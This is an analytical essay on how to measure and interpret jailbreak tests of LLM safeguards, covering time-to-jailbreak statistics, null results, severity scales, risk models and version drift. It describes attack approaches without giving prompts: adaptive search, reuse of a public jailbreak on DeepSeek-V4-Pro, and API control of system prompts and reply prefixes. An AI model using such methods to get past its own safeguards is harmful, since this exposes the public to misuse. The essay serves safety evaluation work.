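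One timing for each of two systems is not much better. Under the same model, if both systems have the same true average, one timing will be at least *r* times as long as the other with probability 2/(1 + *r*). This probability falls to the customary 5% only when the ratio reaches 39. Timings of seven hours and six hours are therefore not enough to rank one system above the other, and even a gap as large as the tenfold one Davies reported between developers would arise by chance 18% of the time. AISI's comparison of 10 minutes with seven hours, a ratio of 42, barely meets the 5% threshold. The 95% interval for the true ratio runs from about 1.1 to 1,600, so "40-fold improvement" is far too precise.

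This calculation is a little unfair to AISI. The best evidence that the older system was weak is that a public attack, which anyone could have repeated, worked on it. An expert is unlikely to have spent seven hours on the newer system if the same attack had worked there. AISI does not say that its expert tried it, but if the expert did and it failed, we can conclude without statistics that the newer system was stronger against that attack.

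The exponential model's assumption of a constant chance of success is also doubtful. A team learns as it works, which should raise its chances, but it also uses up its best ideas. More data would help. If five independent teams took six hours on average, the interval would shrink to between 2.9 and 18.5 hours. Detecting a twofold difference between two systems would take about 17 timings on each. Each timing on a system would need a different team, because a team's second jailbreak usually benefits from its first, and a government institute doesn't have 17 expert teams available.

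Automated attackers can make the repeated attempts. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) treat the time to a first jailbreak as a random quantity and analyze it with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until a patient relapses or dies. They measure this time in attack plans instead of hours. Their system tried up to ten plans on each of 176 prompts, based on 44 harmful tasks, and recorded which plan succeeded first. Prompts on which every plan failed stay in the data. The resulting "discovery curve" shows the share of prompts on which the attacker has succeeded after one plan, two plans and so on.

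Adding up the ten points on this curve gives a single score, which is higher when jailbreaks come early. If two models are each jailbroken on 80% of prompts within ten plans, but one always on the first plan and the other always on the ninth, they have the same final success rate, but the first scores 8 and the second 1.6. This score is a much better basis for ranking models than an afternoon of testing by one expert, provided that the automated attacker resembles the attackers people worry about. Repeating the test makes the estimate more precise, but it doesn't correct for an automated attacker that is less inventive than those attackers.

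### How definitions change the headline

Most automated studies report what share of attacks succeeded and don't measure time. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, June 2026) reports attacks on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a later revision added Fable 5.1. The study used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An attacking model wrote or reworded prompts for each request, and five AI judges from different companies read the answers that a first automated scorer had flagged. An attack counted as a success if at least four judges found the answer harmful.

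This counts successes per harmful request, which doesn't show whether a universal jailbreak exists. A model could resist 97% of such attacks and still have a universal jailbreak that the attacking model never found. Anyone who had that jailbreak would have a success rate closer to 100%.

The rates also depend on how Franco counts them. The table gives results for the two kinds of attack that all three models faced: an adaptive search, which revises its prompts based on the model's answers, and a single persuasive rewording.

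| Counting rule | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one judge of five | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least four judges (headline) | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All five judges | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |
| Four judges, adaptive search, answered prompts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Four judges, persuasion, answered prompts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Franco could have reported a jailbreak success rate of 1.4% or 10.4% for Opus 4.8 from the same answers, depending on how many judges had to agree that an attack succeeded. Opus 4.8 is the weakest of the three models if one judge is enough, but Fable 5.1 is the weakest if four must agree. Fable 5 is the strongest under every rule, but under adaptive search its lead over Opus 4.8 almost disappears when Franco excludes prompts that got no reply. Fable 5 gave no reply to 44% of the attacks, compared with 9% for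 Opus 4.8.

Someone who wants to know what happens once the model starts answering should leave those prompts out. But an empty reply gives an attacker no help, so someone who wants to know how well the whole system protects the public should count it as a success for the safeguard.

The choice of attacks matters just as much. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 also each faced about 47,000 attempts that used fixed disguises, such as encoding the request, and these almost never worked. Including them in the total lowers Opus 4.8's rate from 5.76% to 2.0% and Fable 5's from 2.72% to 0.9%. A developer could therefore improve its headline rate by asking for more tests with outdated attacks.

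Franco concludes that even the best models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". That is true for an attacker who will accept any harmful answer, since Fable 5 gave 620 confirmed ones across all ten categories. It is less true for someone who wants a particular answer, because the strongest attack failed on 95% of requests to Fable 5. The study also leaves out some protections used in commercial products, such as output filters and monitoring. Franco also used a different attacking model against Fable 5.1, so that model's poor result may be partly due to a stronger attacking model.

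Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a security company's public record of safety tests, uses another measure, the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026 it put that chance for chemical misuse at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Readers who see such small figures are unlikely to consider how the chance of success grows when attackers try repeatedly. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. Real attempts are not independent, so the true numbers could be much higher or lower.

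### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

None of these measures captures how serious a particular jailbreak is. When Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide, it published an early draft of a severity scale so that developers and governments could describe jailbreaks in the same terms. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the draft on 3 July. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale covers only hacking and has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

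An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- *Breadth* is how many different targets and tasks it works on.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

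Assessors add up the scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Assessors may raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak has exposed an unknown flaw in widely used software, or because the developer has no quick way to fix it.

The time testers take to find a jailbreak mainly affects its discoverability score. A public technique gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work gets zero. A technique that a trusted tester keeps confidential also gets zero, so a jailbreak found by a government team will often start with a low discoverability score that rises sharply if somebody leaks it.

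Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe. A jailbreak used to find the same flaw today would rate CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it. A severity level therefore needs a date, because the same model behavior rates lower once other tools can do the same thing.

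Something similar happened with real models in 2026. Fasano and colleagues describe Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic at first gave it only to selected defenders. Five months later, GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind, and anyone could download it. On this scale, a jailbreak that unlocked this ability in a closed model would have scored higher on capability gain in the spring than in the autumn. The score would have fallen because attackers could get similar help without the jailbreak, even though the world had not become safer.

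The result thus depends on someone's judgement of what attackers can already do, and a developer has an interest in setting that baseline high. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to outside testers but dispute how severe their findings are. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system in November, modelled on the standard scores for software flaws. Security certification has long used a comparable score, called attack potential, for the difficulty of an attack.

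### From hours of effort to an estimate of risk

Severity levels rank jailbreaks but do not estimate how much harm releasing a model will cause. The 2025 example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, three of whom worked at AISI, attempts such an estimate. It covers novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who would spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm in one particular way.

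Experts first write a set of requests that such a person would make. Each red-team member then tries to get the requests answered, and the developer plots the number answered against the time the member has spent evading safeguards. Bans would keep interrupting this work, so the developer instead tells the testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty, which it estimates in a separate test. The developer combines the curves to derive *E*(*r*), the time it takes to get *r* requests past the safeguards.

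Suppose the novice's project needs 100 requests and they would make five a day with an unprotected model, so the requests would take 20 days. If evading the safeguards takes half a day per request, *E*(100) is 50 days and the project takes 70. But if the novice finds a universal jailbreak after seven hours and can use it for every request, the project takes about 21 days. Seven hours is much longer than 10 minutes, but it adds little to a three-week project. In this model the total delay protects the public, so a safeguard that adds a short delay to every request can be worth more than one that takes a day to break but only has to be broken once.

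Clymer and colleagues assume that the novice's chance of success after 70 days with the safeguarded model equals the chance after 20 days with the unprotected one. In general,

*p*_safeguarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unprotected(*r*/*Q*),

where *Q* is the number of requests per day and *p* is the chance of success after a given time. The expected yearly harm is then

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

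Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, and *f*(*t*) describes how long novices are willing to keep trying. If the safeguards make success take longer than most people will keep trying, the integral becomes small. The developer calculates *R* for a world with the safeguarded model and for a world without any such model, and the difference is the risk the model adds.

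This improves on reporting hours alone, because the developer has to explain how the hours bear on risk. But red-teaming supplies only *E*(*r*). The number of attempts (*a*), the damage (*D*) and the novices' patience come from expert judgement, and the estimated risk is proportional to both *a* and *D*. If the experts overestimate the number of attempts tenfold, the estimated risk is ten times too high, however accurately the red team recorded its hours. Clymer and colleagues call the calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and concede that some of its assumptions are false, though they think a developer can choose values that err on the side of caution.

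The result also depends heavily on several other assumptions. The requests must represent what real attackers would ask. The red team must be at least as capable as the novices, with comparable resources and a strong incentive to succeed. Otherwise its times would be too long and the risk would look too small. The model also treats attempts as independent, which they no longer are once someone publishes a universal jailbreak and others use it.

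For that case, Clymer and colleagues rely on the developer's response. The red team keeps searching after release, and the developer must repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month of seeing the risk approach the limit. In their simulation, the risk takes about three months to exceed the limit after a universal jailbreak appears, because novices need a long time to complete their projects. With other parameters, the developer could have too little time to respond, and the paper doesn't settle how to handle harms that need only a few requests or a few days. Hacking can be that quick, so an attacker with a universal jailbreak like those AISI found in GPT-5.6 may be able to do harm in less than a month.

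## What does it show when testers find no jailbreak?

Testers may find no jailbreak because the safeguard is strong or because their search was weak. Statistics can partly separate these explanations, because a long search would usually defeat a very weak safeguard. How much the result rules out depends on the amount of testing and on whether future attackers will use methods like the testers'.

### What a run of failures rules out

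Suppose that every attempt has the same chance *p* of getting past the safeguard and that the attempts are independent. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

To find the highest success rate *p* that still fits the result tolerably well, we set the chance of *n* failures in a row to 5% and solve for *p*. The answer is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 failures the upper bound is 1%, and after 1,000 it is 0.3%. If the true rate were above 1%, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of failing 300 times in a row.

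This bound applies to a single attempt, and attackers rarely stop at one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. So 300 failed attempts don't rule out that another 300 would very probably break the safeguard.

Testers' attempts are also seldom independent. If they try ten rewordings of each of 30 ideas, and the rewordings of an idea nearly always succeed or fail together, they have in effect made 30 attempts, and the bound is 10%.

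A more serious limitation is that the bound holds only for attempts from the same source as those tested. If testers pick their attacks at random from a list of public jailbreaks, the bound applies only to attacks on that list. It does not cover methods that nobody had yet published, because the testers could not have picked them.

### Counting hours instead of attempts

Human experts don't draw attacks from a list, so their effort is easier to measure in hours. The exponential model used earlier for the spread of times to jailbreak also applies to null results. If a team finds jailbreaks at a constant rate of *λ* per tester-hour, the chance that it finds none in *T* tester-hours is e^(−*λT*).

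If testers find jailbreaks at an average rate of 0.0003 per hour, or one per 3,333 hours, they have a 74% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours. Outsiders who are no more skilled would have a 95% chance of finding at least one if they then spent 10,000 hours on the released model. The testers' report that they found none would still be accurate.

Some models do get that much attention, and testers have put thousands of hours into Fable 5. But a government team of five working full-time for two weeks puts in only 400 hours. If the team finds no jailbreak, the rule of three excludes, with 95% confidence, only rates above 3/400 per hour, meaning systems that the same team would break in less than about 133 tester-hours on average. To be 95% confident that outsiders with 10,000 hours had no more than a 5% chance of finding a jailbreak, testers would have to search for about 584,000 hours without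 finding one, which is nearly 300 years of full-time work for one person.

Even these figures are too favourable to the testers, because attackers vary in skill. Suppose that one person in a hundred finds jailbreaks at a rate of 0.03 per hour and nobody else finds any. The average rate is still 0.0003 per hour, but ten testers who work 100 hours each will now find nothing 91% of the time, because the team probably doesn't include a skilled person. A hundred outsiders working the same hours each will still succeed a little over 60% of the time. The outsiders' chances have fallen too, but the testers' failure to find a jailbreak is now much less informative.

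Shared methods cause a similar problem, because ten testers who have read the same papers and use the same tools will soon repeat one another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes outside red-teamers who return for successive launches and build up their techniques. Experience makes them faster, but OpenAI has probably strengthened its safeguards against their favourite methods. If they find nothing in a new model, this may be partly because the company knows how they work.

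Tester-hours are a doubtful measure of effort when AI programs run the attacks. About 420 copies of an attacking program can run for a combined 10,000 hours in a day, but nobody knows how many hours of human testing that equals. OpenAI used 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, while AISI's experts often found them within hours. Attacking programs also improve as the models that run them improve, so they may find jailbreaks faster after the test than during it.

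### What earlier tests add

Evaluators should interpret a null result in light of what they already knew about similar systems. Suppose that, before a test, an evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance that a system is weak, meaning a jailbreak takes 10 hours of work to find on average, and a 10% chance that it is strong, meaning one takes 1,000 hours. A team then works for 40 hours and finds no jailbreak. This would happen 2% of the time with a weak system and 96% of the time with a strong one. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the system is weak drops from 90% to 15%.

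If one person tests a system for a week and finds no jailbreak, that can change a sensible evaluator's mind about whether the system is weak, but it is almost no evidence that the system is unbreakable. An unbreakable system would survive the 40 hours every time and the strong system survives 96% of the time, so finding no jailbreak barely helps to distinguish them.

Davies put his AISI team's success rate at finding jailbreaks at 100%. Given that record, the natural reading of a null result is that the next jailbreak takes longer to find than the test lasted. Developers may one day build a system that can't be jailbroken, but a short test couldn't show that they had.

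### Attackers who adapt

All these calculations assume that attackers will behave as the testers did. But real attackers see which attempts fail and change their approach, and they have good reason to concentrate on what the testers left out. A sample of past attacks, however large, is therefore a poor guide to future ones.

The best evidence of how much it matters to adapt attacks to a defence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The team tested 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero, using attacks adapted to each one. Some attacks came from automated systems that revised each attempt based on the defence's response. Others came from people in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Adaptive attacks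 succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Only two of the 12 defences were meant mainly to stop jailbreaks, and the best attacks on these succeeded 98% and 100% of the time. The other ten were meant to stop the hijacking of AI agents. For eight set-ups, Nasr and colleagues ran a fixed attack and an adaptive search on the same models and the same scenarios (up to 80), which makes the comparison unusually direct.

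| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
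| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack failed all 80 times on GPT-5 Mini. Applying the rule of three to those failures would have put the success rate below 4%. The adaptive search then succeeded in 75% of the scenarios with no defence added. Although the arithmetic was right, the conclusion would have been badly wrong because all 80 failures came from one attack template.

The contest also shows how much varied skill matters. On 29 scenarios that people and the automated search both attacked, the search succeeded in 69%, the best individual who tried them all succeeded in 75%, and the participants as a group succeeded in every one. The group did better partly because it made more attempts, since the search had a single run at each scenario and hundreds of people may have tried. But the public will also outnumber a government's testers.

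These results don't show that a commercial safeguard would be broken so easily. Nasr and colleagues tested defences one at a time, gave some of the automated attackers descriptions of how the defences worked, and wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it took. Nobody banned the attackers' accounts. Still, the effort was not enormous. When the search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no defence added, it took a median of 58 attempts. They conclude more generally that an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

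Newer models show a similar pattern. In Franco's study, fixed disguises almost never worked on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, while an adaptive search succeeded on about one in ten of the prompts that the models answered. Yet organisations continue to launch tests of known techniques, which are cheap and easy to repeat. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduced a safety index with a test of whether refusals hold under "common adversarial techniques". A perfect score on that test would show only that the common techniques it tried had failed.

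### FAR.AI's null results

FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 provides a particularly well-documented null result. Timm and colleagues started from 67 attack techniques. They adapted most of them from papers, code repositories and online forums rather than copying them, because developers tend to patch the exact wording of public jailbreaks. Combining the techniques gives more than 100 million possible jailbreaks. The test used 1,000 random jailbreaks from this pool and 500 expert ones assembled by a single experienced red-teamer.

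The team first tested each jailbreak on eight harmful requests in each of five areas. If it worked on at least half of the requests in an area, the team tried it on 24 new ones. Jailbreaks that passed that round were tested on the area's full set of 72 requests, and the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak applied to that set. Among the four flagship models, the team found universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated cost of less than $300 for each model. It found none in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models.

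The sampling assumption nearly holds for the random jailbreaks, because the team drew them from a known pool. A thousand failures put the share of universal jailbreaks in that pool below about 0.3%. But the pool holds 100 million jailbreaks, so up to about 300,000 made from the same 67 public techniques could still be universal. The result also doesn't cover jailbreaks that need a new idea.

The automated scorers may also have missed some successes. When reviewers checked 600 scored answers, they found that the scorers had missed 24% of the real jailbreaks. If the scorers missed the same share here, a jailbreak that worked on 75% of requests would have scored about 57% and failed to qualify. This probably doesn't explain the null results, because the reviewers also checked 200 randomly chosen answers from two earlier models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second look found no real jailbreaks.

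FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), uses the null results to estimate that finding a universal jailbreak in either of the two strongest models with FAR.AI's toolkit, if one exists, would likely cost over $14,000. Timm and colleagues use the rule of three to calculate this figure. They assume the highest rate of universal jailbreaks consistent with an unsuccessful search, then calculate what an attacker would spend on average at that rate.

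The full report's figure of $14,200 concerns the average cost of finding a jailbreak, not the minimum. If the average were exactly that, an attacker who tried jailbreaks at random would spend less 63% of the time. The figure is also the same for all 12 combinations of model and area in which random search found nothing, including biology for Grok and Gemini. It measures how far FAR.AI searched, so it would be the same for a model that barely withstood the search and for an unbreakable one.

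Oddly, the report's labels can depend on how many jailbreaks the testers try, even when they find nothing. Timm and colleagues label a result "Strong" if the cost is above $5,000 and "Moderate" if it is between $500 and $5,000. Had they tested a third as many jailbreaks and found nothing, their method would have given a bound of about $4,700, and the same models would have been labelled "Moderate".

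The prices of successful attacks also depend on how they are estimated. The announcement gives $24 for hacking with Grok 4.5, which makes hacking its weakest area. The report's more elaborate estimate, for an attacker who must confirm that a jailbreak works reliably, is $206, which makes hacking the most expensive of the four areas in which Grok failed. Both methods rank the models in the same order.

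### Do the results on GPT-5.6 conflict?

AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6, and FAR.AI found none in GPT-5.6 Sol. The two teams did not run the same test on the same system, so these results alone don't show that FAR.AI's tests missed jailbreaks that AISI's experts could find.

AISI's reported rounds of testing came before the launch on 9 July, and by then OpenAI had worked to mitigate the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported. FAR.AI tested the released model in the week of 13 July. The card doesn't specify which of the three GPT-5.6 models AISI attacked. Some of AISI's jailbreaks worked throughout long hacking tasks, whereas FAR.AI sent one message, sometimes with scripted follow-ups, and scored the model's text replies. AISI's testers could also see the classifiers' verdicts as they worked, while FAR.AI had only an ordinary customer's access.

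Either the repairs or the difference in method could therefore explain the gap. The difference in method is at least a plausible explanation, because AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks after the repairs, and because Timm and colleagues deliberately left out adaptive attacks, which they call "dynamic". They note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to level off. FAR.AI's null results came from those models. It is accurate to say that GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the 1,500 combinations of known techniques that FAR.AI tried in July, and this will remain true whatever AISI finds.

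The version matters for Fable 5 as well. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Anthropic made the model available again on 1 July, after dealing with the jailbreak that had led the US government to restrict it. FAR.AI tested it about two weeks later, so its null result is not evidence about the June version.

### Why a null result still counts

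Null results still have value, and FAR.AI's are quite informative because the same toolkit broke two other models. If it had broken none, the search might have been inadequate. The same 1,000 random combinations included 18 universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the stronger of the two models it broke. If Fable 5 were only as weak as Gemini, the chance that all 1,000 would fail would be less than one in ten million. Luck can't explain the difference, and Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are clearly stronger against these attacks.

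In tests by Nasr and colleagues, the ranking of two models under a fixed attack held under an adaptive search. GPT-5 Mini did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro against the fixed attack in every set-up, and it did better against the adaptive search in all eight. The fixed attack was therefore a fair guide to which model would fail more, although it was a very poor guide to how often GPT-5 Mini would fail. It was much less useful for choosing among defences, since every defence on GPT-5 Mini got the same score of zero. Two models are thin evidence that rankings based on fixed attacks hold under adaptive ones, but the result is what one would expect if general robustness helps against both.

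A null result can also rule out easy attacks, and many would-be attackers know no others. Somebody who copies a method from a forum and gives up after an evening is a real threat if the method works. Attackers who have to search for a new method must make many attempts, most of which fail, and this gives the developer a chance to detect them through monitoring and ban their accounts. A safeguard that has withstood publicly known techniques may therefore protect the public substantially even though an expert can break it. Testing known techniques is the right way to check for this protection, and a government could reasonably require every model to pass such a test.

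Under FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, no known or readily discoverable version of the listed jailbreaks should reliably get usable help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Timm and colleagues treat failure as proof that a model lacks state-of-the-art security, since other developers already use defences that would have stopped the attacks. They don't treat a pass as proof of security, and the announcement says that a null result is "not a certificate of safety". It suggests that governments use the standard as a condition for buying AI systems, or to decide which models need closer testing.

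Passing will probably become weaker evidence over time. Once a standard is public, developers can train their models and classifiers on the listed techniques and their combinations, which is partly what FAR.AI wants. The models would then be safer against those techniques, but testers could infer less from a later pass about how the models handle other techniques. FAR.AI has held some attacks back and plans to revise the list, which should slow this down.

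## Which version of a system does a result cover, and for how long?

In a safeguard test, testers attack one build of a model, with particular classifiers switched on, through one access route and one kind of account, using one list of harmful requests. Their finding is a point-in-time result, meaning it holds for that configuration on the dates of the test. Companies often sell several configurations under one name and keep changing them, so a claim about "the model" usually includes configurations that nobody tested.

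### What a configuration includes

A product name doesn't reliably identify the system that testers attacked. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it also gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted. A null result on Fable 5 therefore doesn't cover Mythos 5. OpenAI gave only two of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, a new kind of classifier that monitors the model's internal activity while it writes. A finding that GPT-5.6 blocked an attack might therefore be true of Sol but not of Luna, the third model.

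The same safeguards can also perform differently on an updated model. OpenAI trains and tunes the new classifiers separately for each model because internal patterns differ between models. OpenAI described its August updates to GPT-5.6 as having "the same set of safeguards", but readers can't tell from that description whether the safeguards work as well as they did in July.

Switching classifiers on or off can greatly change a result. With OpenAI's best automated jailbreak, Sol solved 83% of the CyberGym tasks when blocking was off, but only 10% and later 0% when it was on. Somebody could truthfully quote any of these figures as the jailbreak's success rate. OpenAI reports that AISI disabled Sol's hacking classifiers for a capability test that began on 25 July 2026, so a successful simulated attack in that test would be no evidence that an ordinary customer could get the same help.

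The access route matters because some routes give users more control. Someone typing into a chat window usually controls only their own messages. Developers who connect through an API, or programming interface, can often also write standing instructions for the model and sometimes the opening words of its reply. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports three ways of breaking the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, two of which needed this extra control. Testers who used only a chat window could not have tried those two, so if they failed to break the safeguards, that result would not cover the API.

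Account controls can give two people different systems on the same day. OpenAI lets vetted security researchers get help from GPT-5.6 that it denies to others, and it can move a suspicious account to stricter blocking. On its later model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also refuses a broader range of hacking requests from accounts it considers higher risk. If OpenAI flags a tester's account halfway through a test, the tester may spend the second half attacking a stricter system than a new customer would get.

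Readers can just as easily overlook which harms a result covers. In FAR.AI's leaderboard tests, Timm and colleagues used expert-guided search and found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. The developer, xAI, could truthfully advertise this improvement, even though Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in the other four areas. The list of harms also depends on the developer's policy. OpenAI lets ordinary users get help when they search code for vulnerabilities themselves, but it prohibits long automated searches of other people's live systems. If testers count only answers that break the policy, a developer can lower its jailbreak count by permitting more.

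Testers can sometimes extend a result to a configuration they didn't test. A failure to find a jailbreak should carry over to a configuration that differs only by blocking more, and a successful jailbreak should carry over to one that differs only by blocking less. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer has to show that the tested safeguards are a "conservative proxy" for the deployed ones, meaning no stronger in any way that matters. Their hypothetical developer repairs the test system after every three answered requests, or once a day if that comes sooner, but repairs the public system only once a day. This could make the safeguards look stronger in the test than they are in deployment, but they argue that it doesn't, because experts judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. Most real updates make a system stricter in some ways and looser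 in others, so neither kind of result carries over without a new test.

### Open weights

The safety case also assumes that nobody outside the company is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. Publishing the weights invalidates this assumption, so CAISI treated its results for open-weight models as a lower bound on misuse. A favourable result for such a model covers only people who use the weights unmodified.

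An unfavourable result lasts much longer. As Struppek and colleagues point out, developers cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded. A jailbreak that works on a given file will still work on it in ten years, even if the developer changes its own service or publishes a safer version.

An open-weight model's name can also be ambiguous, because many companies host such models. Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics* concerns a build labelled 0813, apparently for 13 August. Struppek and colleagues had published their findings on DeepSeek-V4-Pro three months earlier. Readers can't tell from the name alone whether those findings apply to the later build.

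### A jailbreak that outlived its model

The test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro that FAR.AI published on 11 May 2026 shows why evaluators should keep old jailbreaks. Struppek and colleagues first sent the model direct requests for harmful information about cyberattacks, terrorism and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it refused them all. They then tried three attacks through DeepSeek's own API.

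| Attack | Attacker's time | What the attacker must control | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak for the previous model | About 15 minutes | User's message | 100% |
| Second attack | About 45 minutes | User's message and standing instructions | 99.6% |
| Third attack | About 150 minutes | Both of these and the start of the reply | 99.6% |

Somebody had shared the first jailbreak on social media for use on DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on V4-Pro. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. Struppek and colleagues don't give the number of requests, but with success rates this high, a larger sample would hardly change the conclusion.

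They infer that if DeepSeek updated the model's safeguards, the updates failed to address a publicly known weakness. That seems right, at least for the API in May. An evaluator who assumed that findings on V3.2 no longer applied once V4-Pro came out would have missed the weakness. One who made only direct requests could have truthfully reported that the model refused 100% of them.

A jailbreak that worked on an old model is an easy and obvious thing to try on a new one, though it may not work. A null result on the old model is much weaker evidence about the new one, because attackers can look for whatever has changed. Evaluators should therefore rerun old jailbreaks on each new model and also search for new jailbreaks. OpenAI describes rerunning old jailbreaks, which software engineers call regression testing, as part of its preparation of Astra.

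### How a result goes out of date

A result probably goes out of date most often because the developer changes the system, and a newer version isn't always stricter. In OpenAI's tests of severe biological requests, run without the outer monitoring, GPT-5.5 gave safe responses 95.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 94.3%, which OpenAI calls a slight regression. Over the same period, the share of harmless biology requests that the model handled without needless refusal rose from 91.7% to 98.9%.

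Developers also face pressure after launch to block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively at first, knowing they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said it was working to reduce these errors as quickly as it could. OpenAI says it also started conservatively with GPT-5.6 and plans to reduce the inconvenience to legitimate users. Both companies intend to keep the safeguards strong, and a more accurate classifier can block fewer harmless requests without letting through more harmful ones. But a test at launch may measure the safeguards at their strictest, and only a later test can show whether adjustments have weakened them.

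A repair also changes the system, so if nobody retests it afterwards, the last independent finding applies to a version that no longer exists. This happened with GPT-5.5.

A result can go out of date even if the developer changes nothing, because someone may invent a new class of attack or build better tools for finding attacks. In February 2026, AISI announced a new automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. On 3 August, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI added tests with GPT-Red to the system card. GPT-Red is an attacking model that OpenAI trained to keep discovering new strategies, and it is especially good at planting hostile instructions for AI agents. If criminals acquire a similar tool for jailbreaks, a search that seemed thorough in July may look inadequate by winter.

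Finally, a private technique can become public, and then the time experts took to find it no longer measures the protection the safeguard gives. Clymer and colleagues note that people who find and share jailbreaks need not intend any harm.

### Has the developer fixed the weakness or blocked the prompt?

A developer's announced fix may block only the reported jailbreak and leave the underlying weakness in place. For this reason, Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them, though an exact copy was enough to break DeepSeek-V4-Pro. AISI likewise expected to find more jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 like those it had reported.

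CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, shows how much results can differ between old attacks and attacks developed for a new version. An upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted previously tested attacks much better than the version before it. But when CAISI and AISI developed attacks specifically for the upgraded model, the success rate rose from 11% for the strongest earlier attack to 81% for the strongest new one. They developed the attacks on one random set of tasks and measured them on another, so the attacks weren't simply fitted to the test. The attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces. A regression test that only reran the old attacks would have correctly shown an improvement but missed most of the remaining danger.

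To verify a fix, testers should first rerun the reported jailbreak, which may take only minutes. They should then try variants that rely on the same mechanism and that the developer hasn't seen. If the developer has trained its classifiers on the variants, blocking them proves little. For a similar reason, the hypothetical developer in the safety case doesn't train on the red team's attempts, except through its routine repairs. Finally, the original team should get more time to attack the repaired system, in the build that customers will use.

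If all this fails to produce a jailbreak, the testers can report that the original jailbreak and 200 variants failed, and that 30 hours of new work found nothing. This is another null result, so they can report that the weakness is gone only if they understand its cause well enough to show that the developer has removed it.

### An expiry date or a list of events?

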